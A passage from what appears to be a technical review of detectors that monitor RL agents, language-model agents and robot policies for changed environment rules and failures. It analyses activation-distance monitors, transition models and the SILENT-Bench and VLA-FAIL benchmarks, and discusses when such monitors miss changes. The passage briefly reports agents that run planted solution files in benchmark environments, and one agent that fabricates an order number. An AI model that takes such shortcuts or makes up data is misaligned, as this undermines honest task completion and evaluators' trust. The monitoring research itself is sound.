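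This limits every detector of this kind. Let $d_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the share of steps that the agent spends in state $s$ before the change, and $d_{\text{new}}(s)$ the share afterwards. With a fixed threshold, the same states raise an alarm before and after. Their total share under $d_{\text{old}}$ is the false-positive rate, and their total share under $d_{\text{new}}$ is the detection rate. The detection rate therefore cannot exceed the false-positive rate by more than

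$$\delta=\tfrac12\sum_s \lvert d_{\text{new}}(s)-d_{\text{old}}(s)\rvert ,$$

which is the share of steps that would have to move to other states to turn one distribution into the other. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a detector that flags 5% of normal steps flags at most 15% of the steps after the change, and its AUROC is at most 0.595. If the agent's visits don't change at all, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, whichever layer the detector reads and however it computes the score.

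An agent that chooses its direction in the corridor by tossing a coin is an example of that extreme case, because swapping its controls doesn't change how often it visits each cell. The agent that heads for the lamp is easier to detect. After the swap at step 60, it reaches the left wall in four steps and spends the remaining 36 pushing against it. The mix of states it visits soon becomes very unusual, but no single score does, so a detector would have to react to the same ordinary score repeating 36 times.

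### Surprise at the transition

The swap is much easier to detect with a model that predicts each move from the agent's cell and command. If the model gives the expected move a probability of 0.98 and the opposite move 0.02, the surprise rises from 0.02 nats at a normal move to 3.9 nats at the first move after the swap. The table shows the steps around the swap, with invented distance scores.

| Step | Command | Cell reached | Distance score in normal runs | Distance score now | Surprise (nats) |
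|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | right | 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 59 | right | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 60 | right | 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 61 | right | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

The agent reaches cell 4 at steps 58 and 60, and the distance score is 1.1 both times. Only the surprise differs.

The number of false alarms depends on why the model assigns 2% probability to unexpected outcomes. A threshold of 2 nats raises no false alarms if the controls never slip in normal operation, but about 1.2 in the 60 steps before the swap if they slip on 2% of moves. Requiring two surprising moves in a row would delay the real alarm by one step but, if slips are independent, reduce false alarms to about one in 40 runs.

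A detector could also get this evidence by scoring pairs of consecutive activations. When the lamp is in cell 8, the trained agent always moves from cell 5 to cell 6. An activation for cell 5 followed by one for cell 4 therefore never occurs in normal runs, even though both activations are common. For the coin-tossing agent, a step from cell 5 to cell 4 is normal, so the detector would also need the command.

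### Agents with memory

A recurrent network computes its activation from its previous activation, its last command, and the new observation, $h_t=f(h_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$. A language model that reads its whole transcript has access to the same evidence. After the swap, the input to such a network contains a pairing that never occurred in training, so the limit above no longer applies.

The activations may still not change much. During training, an agent that chose "right" always moved right, so a network that remembered the agent's last two positions gained no information by also remembering the command. It could forget the command without losing any reward, but then it could not represent a mismatch between the command and the movement. Whether a particular policy remembers the command has to be tested.

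Memory helps detection in networks that learn to predict. Danesh and Fern trained recurrent networks to predict the next observation from earlier observations, without reading the agent's actions. When they replaced the recurrent memory with a fixed window of recent observations, the AUROC averaged over sensor faults and changed dynamics fell from 0.890 to 0.783 on a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and from 0.865 to 0.798 on a simulated four-legged robot. But a policy has to remember only what helps it choose an action, which may leave out information that these networks needed to predict the next observation.

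### Models that predict the next state

Transition detectors use a separate model for this prediction. The developer fits this model on normal runs, and the detector compares each prediction with what the environment does.

The standard example is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023. It consists of several networks, each of which reads a state and an action and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The detector draws several candidate next states $\hat s$ from each network. In the version that Mittag and colleagues use, the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest candidate:

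$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\,\bigl\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $m$ counts the networks and $k$ the draws from each.

Using the closest candidate keeps the score low for outcomes that are normal but hard to predict. Suppose a gust carries an object to position 0 or position 10 with equal probability. A model that predicts only the average, 5, has a squared error of 25 either way. If the candidates cover both outcomes, one is usually close to the actual position. However, widely scattered candidates will also keep the score low after a real change.

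A forward likelihood takes the usual size of the errors into account. Let $f(s_t,a_t)$ be the predicted change in the state and $e_t=s_{t+1}-s_t-f(s_t,a_t)$ the prediction error. If normal errors are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_f$, the surprise at a transition is

$$-\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=\tfrac12\,e_t^\top\Sigma_f^{-1}e_t+\text{constant}.$$

Apart from the factor and the constant, this is the squared Mahalanobis distance again, but of the prediction error instead of the activation.

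Some detectors that use a transition model still miss these rule changes, just as detectors that use single activations do. Ensemble disagreement trains several models to predict the next state and scores how much their predictions differ. It never compares the predictions with the actual next state, so the score depends only on the current state and action. In a familiar state, the predictions remain similar even when the new rule has made them all wrong.

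Nasvytis and colleagues argue that prediction error can also miss disturbances that are correlated over time, because each step may differ only slightly from the model's prediction. They propose judging a window of observations as a whole, using statistics such as autocorrelations. Their objection applies when a rule changes slightly but permanently, because no single transition looks unusual.

Changed dynamics were already harder to detect in the early experiments. In seven simulated environments, Danesh and Fern obtained AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96 for faulty sensors, but only 0.77 to 0.83 for wind, altered gravity and altered body parts, averaged over four kinds of predictor. Their average delays for changed dynamics were 5.3 to 7.5 steps, but a short delay is weak evidence of detection when false alarms are frequent. On a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, for example, the delay was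 6.75 steps with a false-positive rate of 14%. An alarm that went off at random on 14% of steps would first go off after about 7 steps on average, though the comparison is rough because real false alarms come in clusters.

### Four changed rules on a moon lander

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in the simulated moon lander. The policy reads eight numbers giving the lander's position, speed, tilt, rotation and leg contacts, then fires one of three engines or none. They fitted the detectors on 30 normal runs and introduced each anomaly a third of the way into 20 others. All AUROCs and false-positive rates here use the matched-time comparison with an unchanged twin run.

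The next table gives averages over all nine anomalies for five of the detectors. The false-positive rates are measured at 95% detection. The delays are measured at each detector's own threshold and have a maximum of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a window of states | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Estimated density of states | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
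| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |

The Mahalanobis detector in this benchmark uses features of the lander's state, not the policy network's activations, so the 0.649 doesn't measure how well an activation monitor would perform. The policy receives only the current eight numbers, so its activations can't contain any information that those numbers lack. But a hidden layer may arrange that information in a way that a Gaussian fits better or worse, so a distance on activations could score above or below 0.649.

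Five of the nine anomalies alter only the recorded observations, and detectors found four of these almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.997 or more. The fifth delays the readings, so every observation is real but out of date, and the best detector on it, PEDM, reached only 0.697. The other four anomalies change what a command does while the lander is flying.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Mean delay (steps) |
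|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every movement enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Enlargement that grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Stuck engine control | Density of states | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements enlarged only when the agent chooses the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

A false-positive rate of 17% means about 57 flagged steps in the last 334 steps of a normal run. The rate also depends on the size of the change. It was 17% when the lander's every movement was 2.2 times its normal size. When movements were only 15% larger than normal, PEDM's false-positive rate was 70% and its AUROC was 0.608.

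A density estimate that ignores the commands was best at detecting the stuck engine control, even though the fault should suit a transition model because the recorded command no longer matches what the lander does. The fault quickly carries the lander into states it seldom visits in normal runs, and Mittag and colleagues warn that the result measures these consequences instead of diagnosing the engine. Even the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.889. In the limit on state-only detectors, $\delta$ is large for this fault.

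The change tied to the main engine was the hardest of the four to detect, possibly in part because of how the benchmark labels it. Every step after the onset counts as anomalous, even when the agent chooses another action and the lander moves normally. If the agent chose the main engine on 27% of steps, a detector that was perfect on those steps and at chance on the rest would have an AUROC of $0.27+0.73\times0.5=0.635$, almost exactly PEDM's result. But the labels cannot be the whole explanation, because the mean detection delay equals the maximum of 334 steps. This means PEDM never raised an alarm in any of the 20 runs, so even the altered movements must have stayed below its threshold.

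Statistics over a window of states were a practical alternative to PEDM for the enlarged movements. Their AUROC was 0.899, a little below PEDM's, but their first alarm came after 27 steps on average, compared with 297 for PEDM. Part of this difference comes from PEDM's stricter threshold, which is the maximum of the normal scores, while most of the other detectors use a high percentile.

### Six environments and a reverse model

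Results from one lander and one trained policy may not carry over to other agents. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten independently trained policies in each. The environments are the lander, Acrobot, three simulated robots that learn to move, and a small version of the video game Breakout. The team chose the anomaly sizes before running any detector, so that the choice could not favour one of them.

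Their new detector, ACTI, adds a second model that runs time backwards. A forward model $q_f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reverse model $q_r$ recovers the current state from the next state and the same action. The detector compares the two log likelihoods:

$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

A normal transition that is hard to predict in both directions should lower both terms, so the difficulty cancels. The detector then subtracts from $i_t$ its mean at the same step number in normal runs, takes the absolute value, divides by the normal standard deviation at that step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

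ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. It also had the lowest false-positive rate at 95% detection, at 12.8%, compared with 22.0% for PEDM. These gains did not come from the reverse model. A control called ACTI-Forward, which uses only the forward model with the same calibration and averaging, had an AUROC 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that is not statistically significant, and raised alarms 2.2 steps earlier. The team therefore recommends the forward-only version. They suggest that the calibration already removes most of the difficulty that the reverse model was supposed to cancel, or that the two models make correlated errors because they learn from the same transitions.

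In a test at medium severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but added four steps to the detection delay. Comparing each score with normal scores at the same step number added 0.009 to the AUROC and shortened the delay by 16 steps. This comparison suits runs that all follow a similar course. It would be harder to apply to a language agent, whose step 30 may fall at the start of one task and the end of another.

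The 0.958 is weak evidence about detecting changed rules, because it averages results for the four anomalies that the team could apply properly in every environment, and three of these corrupt the observations. Only the fourth, the stuck control, changes the dynamics. The next table shows separate results for the other changes to the dynamics in three environments. Its column for transitions without actions refers to a variant of ACTI whose models take only pairs of states as input.

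| Change | Mahalanobis distance on states | Transitions without actions | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, every movement enlarged | 0.545 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| Lander, gradual enlargement | 0.533 | 0.720 | 0.729 |
| Acrobot, every movement enlarged | 0.537 | 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Acrobot, gradual enlargement | 0.522 | 0.879 | 0.894 |
| Acrobot, one action weakened | 0.501 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Breakout, every change enlarged | 0.835 | 0.890 | 0.727 |
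| Breakout, gradual enlargement | 0.769 | 0.809 | 0.667 |
| Breakout, one action weakened | 0.419 | 0.897 | 0.600 |

On the lander and Acrobot, the distance on single states performs close to chance for all five changes, as expected from the argument about state-only scores when agents stay in familiar states. Ensemble disagreement does hardly better, with AUROCs between 0.512 and 0.587. The models that compare a prediction with the outcome do much better on most of the changes. However, for the lander's enlarged movements, PEDM scores 0.790, averaged over five sizes of change and ten policies, which is well below the 0.927 in the earlier benchmark.

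Breakout is different because the fault acts on the observations returned to the agent, not on the full game state. Enlarging the difference between two frames may produce images that look unusual by themselves, which would explain why a distance on single states reaches 0.835 there. The table leaves out the three moving robots. The stuck control is the only changed rule tested on them, because large enough changes to their dynamics made the simulations numerically unstable and weakening one action failed other checks.

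Adding the action to the models raised the average AUROC over the four common anomalies by only 0.010 and triggered the alarm about six steps earlier. Mittag and colleagues point out that their policies nearly always choose the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. The lamp-seeking agent in the corridor is similar, but for the coin-tossing agent the action is indispensable. A language agent that samples its words at random falls between these cases.

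Knowing the action helps only a little, which also makes a detector based on pairs of activations more plausible. If two consecutive states are usually enough to detect a rule change, two consecutive activations may be enough too, provided that they retain the relevant parts of the state. None of these experiments fits such a detector to a policy's activations.

The team also checked for drift by labelling the later part of unchanged runs as anomalous. Eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, separated the later steps from the earlier ones with statistical significance. Such drift can distort results considerably. In a pilot that used one policy per environment and compared scores within the same run, adding the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09 instead of 0.010.

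A twin run removes this error from an experiment, but a deployed agent has no twin. The thresholds in the study were set to flag about 5% of normal steps, or 25 steps in a normal run of 500. At those thresholds, ACTI took 11.1 steps on average to raise its first alarm after a change. Random alarms on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps, so ACTI is faster than chance. This simple comparison understates the difference because ACTI averages over the last 20 steps, which makes its false alarms cluster.

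### Prediction error from the agent's own world model

All the transition models so far are separate from the policy, but some agents already contain one. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a world model together with the policy. The world model keeps a recurrent state that summarises the past, including the agent's actions, and a latent state that encodes the newest observation. It can predict future latent states and decode them into observations and rewards, and the policy learns mostly from these predictions.

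In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) use the world model's prediction errors to decide when a robot should start learning again. At each step, the model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards. Once the actual values arrive, the detector averages the absolute observation errors over the 15 steps and all observation variables, and the absolute reward errors over the 15 steps. It raises an alarm when either average is more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean.

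One simulated test halved the gear ratio of a random joint on a two-dimensional walking figure, and another cut the speed of three leg motors on a four-legged robot to a third. Both changes triggered an alarm and then retraining, and the agents recovered in most runs. For the four-legged robot, the first sign of the change was a large drop in reward, which a monitor could not use if the agent receives no reward after deployment.

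The third test used a real model car. When Domberg and Schildbach moved the policy from its simulator to the car, the observation error surged immediately, and crashes followed. After the car had relearned to drive, they pulled socks over its rear wheels to reduce the friction. The car now slipped and sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error hardly changed. The prediction error for one variable, the speed at which the car turns, had a clear peak. They suspect that averaging over all the variables hid this peak.

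Suppose, for example, that the observation has ten variables whose errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the new rule raises one of the errors by 5. The average error rises by 0.5. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, so the rise is only 1.6 standard deviations, below the threshold of three. A separate threshold for each variable would easily catch the change, but it would also create ten chances for a false alarm at every step.

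The experiments show that a world model's error can reveal a change, but not how reliably, because the study gives no AUROC or false-positive rate. If the two averages in normal driving were Gaussian and independent of each other and from step to step, each would lie more than three standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, on 0.27% of steps. At the car's 20 steps a second, one of the two would raise a false alarm about every nine seconds. Neighbouring errors share most of their 15 steps, so in practice false alarms would come in clusters with longer gaps between them. The rolling mean could also hide a slow change, because it rises along with the error.

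Reading the world model's internal states directly might avoid translating predictions back into observations. The model predicts a latent state before the observation arrives and encodes another afterwards, and the difference between the two is a form of surprise in the agent's own activations. Domberg and Schildbach found the simple error sufficient for their needs, but they mention that other researchers have investigated a more sophisticated choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

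### A controller that switches on latent distance

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) is the closest test of the distance score itself as a warning of a changing environment. It uses the score to choose between two controllers for a simulated particle accelerator beam. One is a trained policy that sets the strengths of 22 magnets quickly but is unreliable outside its training conditions. The other, extremum seeking, makes small changes to the settings and follows whatever improves the beam. It needs no model of the accelerator, but it is slow and can get stuck on a mediocre setting.

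The detector reads the beam's profile, which consists of four curves with 4,000 points each. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, learned to reduce each profile to three numbers $z$ from 680,000 normal examples. Its training pushes these numbers towards independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. With that distribution as the reference, the squared Mahalanobis distance is simply

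$$d^2=z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2 .$$

The policy acts while $d^2$ stays below a threshold, and extremum seeking takes over above it.

To simulate a drifting environment, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet along the beamline by up to a metre. The magnets had stayed in place during training, so this move changed the effects of the same settings. The 128 profiles recorded as the magnet moved gradually left the cloud of normal profiles. In the plotted distances, normal profiles mostly lie between 2 and 4, and profiles with a large displacement lie between about 5 and 6.

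This gap may be too narrow for a useful alarm. If the plotted values are squared distances, the normal range fits a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 3. But then 17% of normal profiles would exceed 5 and 11% would exceed 6, so a threshold low enough to detect the displaced magnet would often switch controllers unnecessarily. If the values are not squared, a distance of 5 would be extremely rare under the assumed Gaussian, but only 26% of normal profiles should lie above 2, which contradicts the plotted range. In either case, the threshold would have to be set from measured normal scores. Saxena and Scheinker treat the threshold as a value to calibrate and report no detection delay or false-positive rate. They leave testing the complete switching controller under broader disturbances to future work.

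The three numbers are also activations of the monitor's own network, whereas the Atari detector of Zhang and colleagues uses activations of the policy. The displaced magnet makes the observations look abnormal. The beam's envelope develops sharp excursions and can grow until it touches the pipe wall, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error rises. The test therefore shows that a latent distance can follow a physical change whose effects are visible in single observations.

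The detector could miss a smaller displacement because, like the corridor agent's distance score, it lacks necessary context. It uses the beam's profile but not the magnet settings that produced it. The normal examples come from many different settings, so a slightly displaced magnet could produce a profile that would be normal for some other setting, and the distance would stay small. A model that predicted the profile from the settings could detect the mismatch, because the profile would be wrong for those particular settings.

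## Activation monitors on running language-model agents and robots

Two studies of agent behaviour suggest that language-model agents often see evidence that a rule has changed but continue as before. An agent reads the result of every action it takes, so it could notice the change by itself. A separate monitor would add little if agents did this reliably and adjusted their plans.

### How agents respond to changed surroundings

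Singh and colleagues started from command-line tasks that an agent had already solved. GPT-5.5 examined the successful runs for assumptions missing from the instructions, such as a certain folder being writable. It then altered the environment so that one assumption no longer held, for instance by making the folder read-only. The team kept an altered task only if the old solution failed and an adapted one succeeded. The goal and the instructions stayed the same, and nobody told the agent about the change. Some alterations are rule changes, meaning that the environment responds differently to the same command. Others affect what the agent can see or which tools it has.

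Seven models attempted 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, five times each. On average they solved 84.1% of the original tasks and 53.4% of the altered ones. A model's score on the original tasks was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the original tasks and 61.9% of the altered ones, while Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7% and 74.7%.

A judge based on GPT-5.5 marked how far the agent got in each run. GPT-5.5 recognised that something had changed in 80.6% of its runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%. Grok-4.20 recognised a change in 80.0% of its runs but revised its strategy in only 47.1%, so in about a third of its runs it noticed the change without acting on it. A monitor could help in those runs, but it might not need activations, since the judge identified them from the transcript. In the roughly one-fifth of runs where the agent gave no sign of noticing,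 activations would help only if they contained evidence of the change that didn't appear in the text.

When the instructions described exactly what had changed, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. An alarm from an activation monitor would probably help less, because it signals only that something is unusual, and only after the agent has encountered it.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to unexpected help by putting a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the working folder. Depending on the model, agents came across the file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50% of all runs. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, the help text described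 a command that returns the full solution. The model gpt-oss-120b read that description in 97.5% of its runs but used the command in 0.5%.

Agents may leave some of the solutions they find unused because they treat ready-made answers as cheating. But two findings look more like habit than restraint. When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a file-editing tool in addition to the command line, the agents used fewer of the solutions they had found. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned more, its use of them rose from 18% to 46% on Terminal-Bench.

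An observation that an agent ignores may not affect its behaviour, so a monitor that tracks behaviour would miss it. Both studies measured behaviour and did not establish whether the models' activations reflected the observations that the agents ignored.

### SILENT-Bench

Naagarajan and Streif's monitor for customer-service agents reads activations. They tested it on SILENT-Bench, a collection of runs from τ-bench. In τ-bench, an agent with a fixed set of tools serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. A run counts as a success if the database ends up in the right state, regardless of what the agent told the customer. The main test has 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, of which only 64 succeeded.

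Most of the 596 failures are inconspicuous. Typically, the agent looks up the customer's details and politely hands over to a human without changing the reservation. In all but 66 failures, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped.

Naagarajan and Streif score a run by how far its most unusual step is from the steps of successful runs. When they score a successful run, they leave its own steps out of the comparison. They use the 4,096 numbers in the final layer because that layer gave the best results of those they tried.

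They compare this score with the length of the transcript, the number of steps, and a score based on a text embedding. The embedding converts the agent's messages into a list of numbers, and the score is how far these lie from those of successful runs. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
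| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

On the airline runs, the activation distance is only 0.014 better than counting steps. Its advantage comes from the shop runs, where 18 of 460 succeeded. In an earlier set of 115 shop runs with five successes, the activation distance had an AUROC of 0.473, so the shop result warrants some caution.

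Longer runs also tend to get higher scores because a run's score is the maximum over its steps. Suppose 2% of normal steps exceed some threshold, independently of each other. A normal run of 5 steps then has a 10% chance of exceeding it at least once, and a normal run of 15 steps has a 26% chance. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Averaging over steps instead of taking the maximum lowered the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.762 in one set of 165 runs and from 0.810 to 0.651 in another set of 150 runs.

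Naagarajan and Streif correct for length by estimating how each score depends on the logarithm of transcript length and subtracting the predicted part. This lowers the AUROC of the activation distance from 0.787 to 0.679. Correcting for the number of steps might lower it further, because the number of steps predicts failure better than transcript length does and directly inflates a maximum over steps.

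The score performs even worse when no tool returns an error. On 73 such failures and 62 successes, the AUROC was 0.624, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.523 to 0.720. This is the SILENT-Bench figure most relevant to a silent rule change, because the "delete" tool that has begun to archive files also returns no error.

Activations can reveal failures that an agent's wording does not, and vice versa. In one failed run, the agent tried to exchange items in an order whose number, #W0000000, it had made up. The activation was far from normal, although the request read like any other. In another, the agent's only step was to hand the customer to a human, which stood out in its wording but not in its activation.

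#### Labels, timing and other tasks

On the 165 earlier runs, a probe trained on labelled successes and failures did about as well as the distance, with an AUROC of 0.793 against 0.781. The distance scores higher, at 0.842, if successful runs are compared with a reference set that contains them, so that figure is not good evidence that labels are unnecessary. The probe had only 21 successes to learn from, and might well outperform the distance with more.

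The monitor is poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. Its highest-scoring step matched the labelled one in 53% of failed airline runs and 12% of failed shop runs, while always choosing the last step was right in 88% and 96%, respectively. This comparison is hard on the monitor because, in runs where the agent merely gave up, the label by convention marks the point where it gave up. Still, these results give no evidence that the highest-scoring step could show when the environment changed.

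On arithmetic problems, where a failure is a confident wrong answer, results varied with the model. The activation distance scored between 0.63 and 0.81 across seven combinations of model and problem set. Transcript length scored higher in two of them, once by 0.76 to 0.65.

#### Changed conditions in SILENT-Bench

Two of the experiments change the conditions of a run but not the rules. In one, the agent samples each next word according to its probability instead of always picking the most probable word. The AUROC on these runs was 0.793 with the old reference set and 0.814 with a new one. The old monitor could still fail despite this small difference. If all scores rose together, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold would produce many more false alarms.

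The other experiment replaces the language model that plays the customer. The text embedding's AUROC dropped from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation distance's rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. This is good evidence that the activation score depends less on how the customer writes than the text embedding does. But each version of the experiment has its own reference set, taken from runs with the same simulated customer. Fitting the monitor on one customer and running it with the other would have shown whether the score reacts to a change in the agent's surroundings.

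#### When failures are rare

Nearly every alarm in SILENT-Bench is correct because most of its runs fail. In a deployment where failures are rare, most alarms would be false. Naagarajan and Streif calculate this for a score that combines activations, tool errors and the text embedding. It detects 63% of failures at a false-positive rate of 10%, so 25% of its alarms are correct if 5% of runs fail, and 6% are correct if 1% fail. The activation distance alone detects 56% of failures at the same false-positive rate. By the same formula, 23% of its alarms are correct if 5% of runs fail, and 5% are correct if 1% fail.

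They conclude that the monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace that review. Scoring a run takes only about a third of a millisecond on one processor core, because the agent has already computed the activations.

### VLA-FAIL

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) monitors robot arms, each controlled by a vision-language-action model. The model receives camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction, and plans the next 20 or 30 movements. The arm usually carries out 10 of them before the model plans again. The paper tests two such models, X-VLA and the larger π0.5.

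Both models create a plan by gradually refining random noise, so their activations vary from call to call even if nothing in the scene has moved. Seligmann and colleagues remove this variation by using the same noise every time they compute the score. The last layer holds 1,024 numbers for each movement in the plan. For each position in the plan, the detector uses a separate mean and covariance matrix, fitted on the demonstrations from which the model learned the task. Its score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance among these positions.

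A second detector uses only the plans. Each new plan overlaps with the unused part of the previous one, and the detector divides the average distance between their gripper positions by the distance the gripper will move in the new plan. Suppose the old plan put the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm over the next three steps and the new plan puts it at 9, 10 and 11 cm. The average difference is 2 cm and the gripper will move 2 cm, so the score is 1. Because robots sometimes change plans for good reasons, the detector smooths this score heavily. After a lasting jump, the smoothed score takes seven new plans to reflect half of the increase. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either detector does.

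#### Tasks and types of shift

The six real tasks are stacking blocks, filling a drawer with cubes, nesting cups, moving a carrot in a toy kitchen, stacking T-shaped pieces and loading a toy mixer. Each has roughly 80 runs. In a large share of the runs, the team changed the starting scene but kept the task possible. They added a third block, coloured the cubes differently, used cups of other sizes, put distracting objects in the kitchen or moved the mixer further than in training. Every run lasted until its time limit even if the robot had finished, so run length could not indicate failure, unlike in SILENT-Bench.

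The team set the thresholds using 20 successful runs per task, aiming for a false-positive rate of about 5% of runs. The table gives the share of failed runs detected, then the share of successful runs that raised an alarm.

| Task and model | Activation distance | Disagreement between plans | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 7% / 0% | 47% / 0% | 52% / 0% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 3% / 0% | 82% / 14% | 82% / 14% |
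| Drawer, X-VLA | 96% / 7% | 40% / 0% | 96% / 7% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 61% / 12% | 50% / 25% | 69% / 33% |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 100% / 7% | 100% / 14% | 100% / 14% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 1% / 5% | 89% / 7% | 89% / 12% |
| T-shaped pieces, X-VLA | 87% / 0% | 89% / 0% | 89% / 0% |
| T-shaped pieces, π0.5 | 53% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 66% / 0% |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 89% / 17% | 90% / 17% | 92% / 17% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 24% / 0% | 17% / 0% | 33% / 0% |

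(The table omits the cups, because the published figures for the two models are identical in every column, presumably by mistake.)

The share of failures that the activation distance detects ranges from 1% to 100%, partly because the threshold is set from only 20 runs, and a single unusual run can push it above almost all other scores. For the blocks with X-VLA, the threshold caught only 7% of failures, although the scores were informative. The area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of correct alarms over all detection rates, was 0.83, compared with 0.54 for random scores.

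The false-positive rates are just as uncertain. X-VLA stacked the T-shaped pieces successfully in about 22 runs, and 20 of these were used to set the threshold, so the 0% rate is based on about two runs. In the kitchen, the 14% rate is two false positives in 14 runs.

Using separate statistics for each position in the plan clearly helped. With a single Gaussian for all positions, the area for the kitchen with X-VLA fell from 1.00 to 0.67. The fixed noise is less satisfactory because the result can depend on which noise the team drew. For the kitchen with π0.5, the average area over three draws was 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82.

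#### Unfamiliar scenes or failing robots

Most of the failures happened in the altered scenes, so a detector that reacted only to unfamiliar scenes would also predict failure quite well. The published figures combine familiar and altered scenes, so they don't show how well the activation distance separates failures from successes within either group. The distance usually raised its alarm earlier than the disagreement score at a similar accuracy. This would be expected if the distance responds to the scene, because an altered scene is unfamiliar from the start.

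Neither model's input includes earlier images or commands, so with the noise fixed, the activation distance depends only on the current observation. It therefore has the same limit as other detectors that read only the current state. If the arm's motors lost half their strength but the arm stayed in familiar positions, every position would get the same score as before.

The disagreement between plans could increase under such a fault, even though it isn't computed from activations. Each plan implicitly predicts where the gripper will be when the next plan begins. If the weakened arm lags behind, the next plan starts from a different position and disagrees with the old one. Seligmann and colleagues didn't test this, and none of their shifts changes the effects of the robot's commands.

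RAPT, a transition model that predicts the arm's next position from its past positions and commands, did much worse than VLA-FAIL in the kitchen with X-VLA (an area of 0.52 compared with 1.00) and slightly better on the drawer with π0.5 (0.72 compared with 0.68). These tests altered the scene, which gives a model of the arm's motion little to detect, so the comparison doesn't show which method would better detect altered motors.

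### Why detecting failure is not detecting a changed rule

SILENT-Bench and VLA-FAIL both score a monitor against whether a run failed. Failure doesn't show whether the rules changed, because a run can fail under the old rules and a capable agent can succeed under new ones. Singh and colleagues report success rates that we can use to work out how much this matters.

Imagine a perfect failure detector that flags every failed run and no successful one, and use it to detect altered environments. Its detection rate is the share of altered tasks that the agent fails, $f_{\text{new}}$, and its false-positive rate is the share of original tasks that it fails, $f_{\text{old}}$. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for detecting the change is

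$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}}).$$

| Agent | Original tasks failed | Altered tasks failed | AUROC for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0% | 25.5% | 0.61 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 7.3% | 25.3% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5% | 38.1% | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.5% | 76.4% | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.4% | 70.6% | 0.75 |

A detector that perfectly identified GPT-5.5's failed runs would still miss three quarters of the altered environments. Failures become a weaker sign of alteration as an agent adapts better. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, partly on altered tasks. Its failure rate hardly changed on original tasks but fell from 88.9% to 72.4% on new altered tasks. This would lower a perfect failure detector's AUROC for detecting alterations from 0.73 to 0.64.

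These figures don't limit an activation score, because it could react to the change itself and not only to the failure. Agents that adapted well took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on average in altered environments and spent some of their effort diagnosing the problem. If a monitor flagged such a run and the agent then succeeded, an evaluation based on failures, such as SILENT-Bench's, would count a false alarm. A developer who tuned the monitor to avoid such alarms could make it stop detecting the change.

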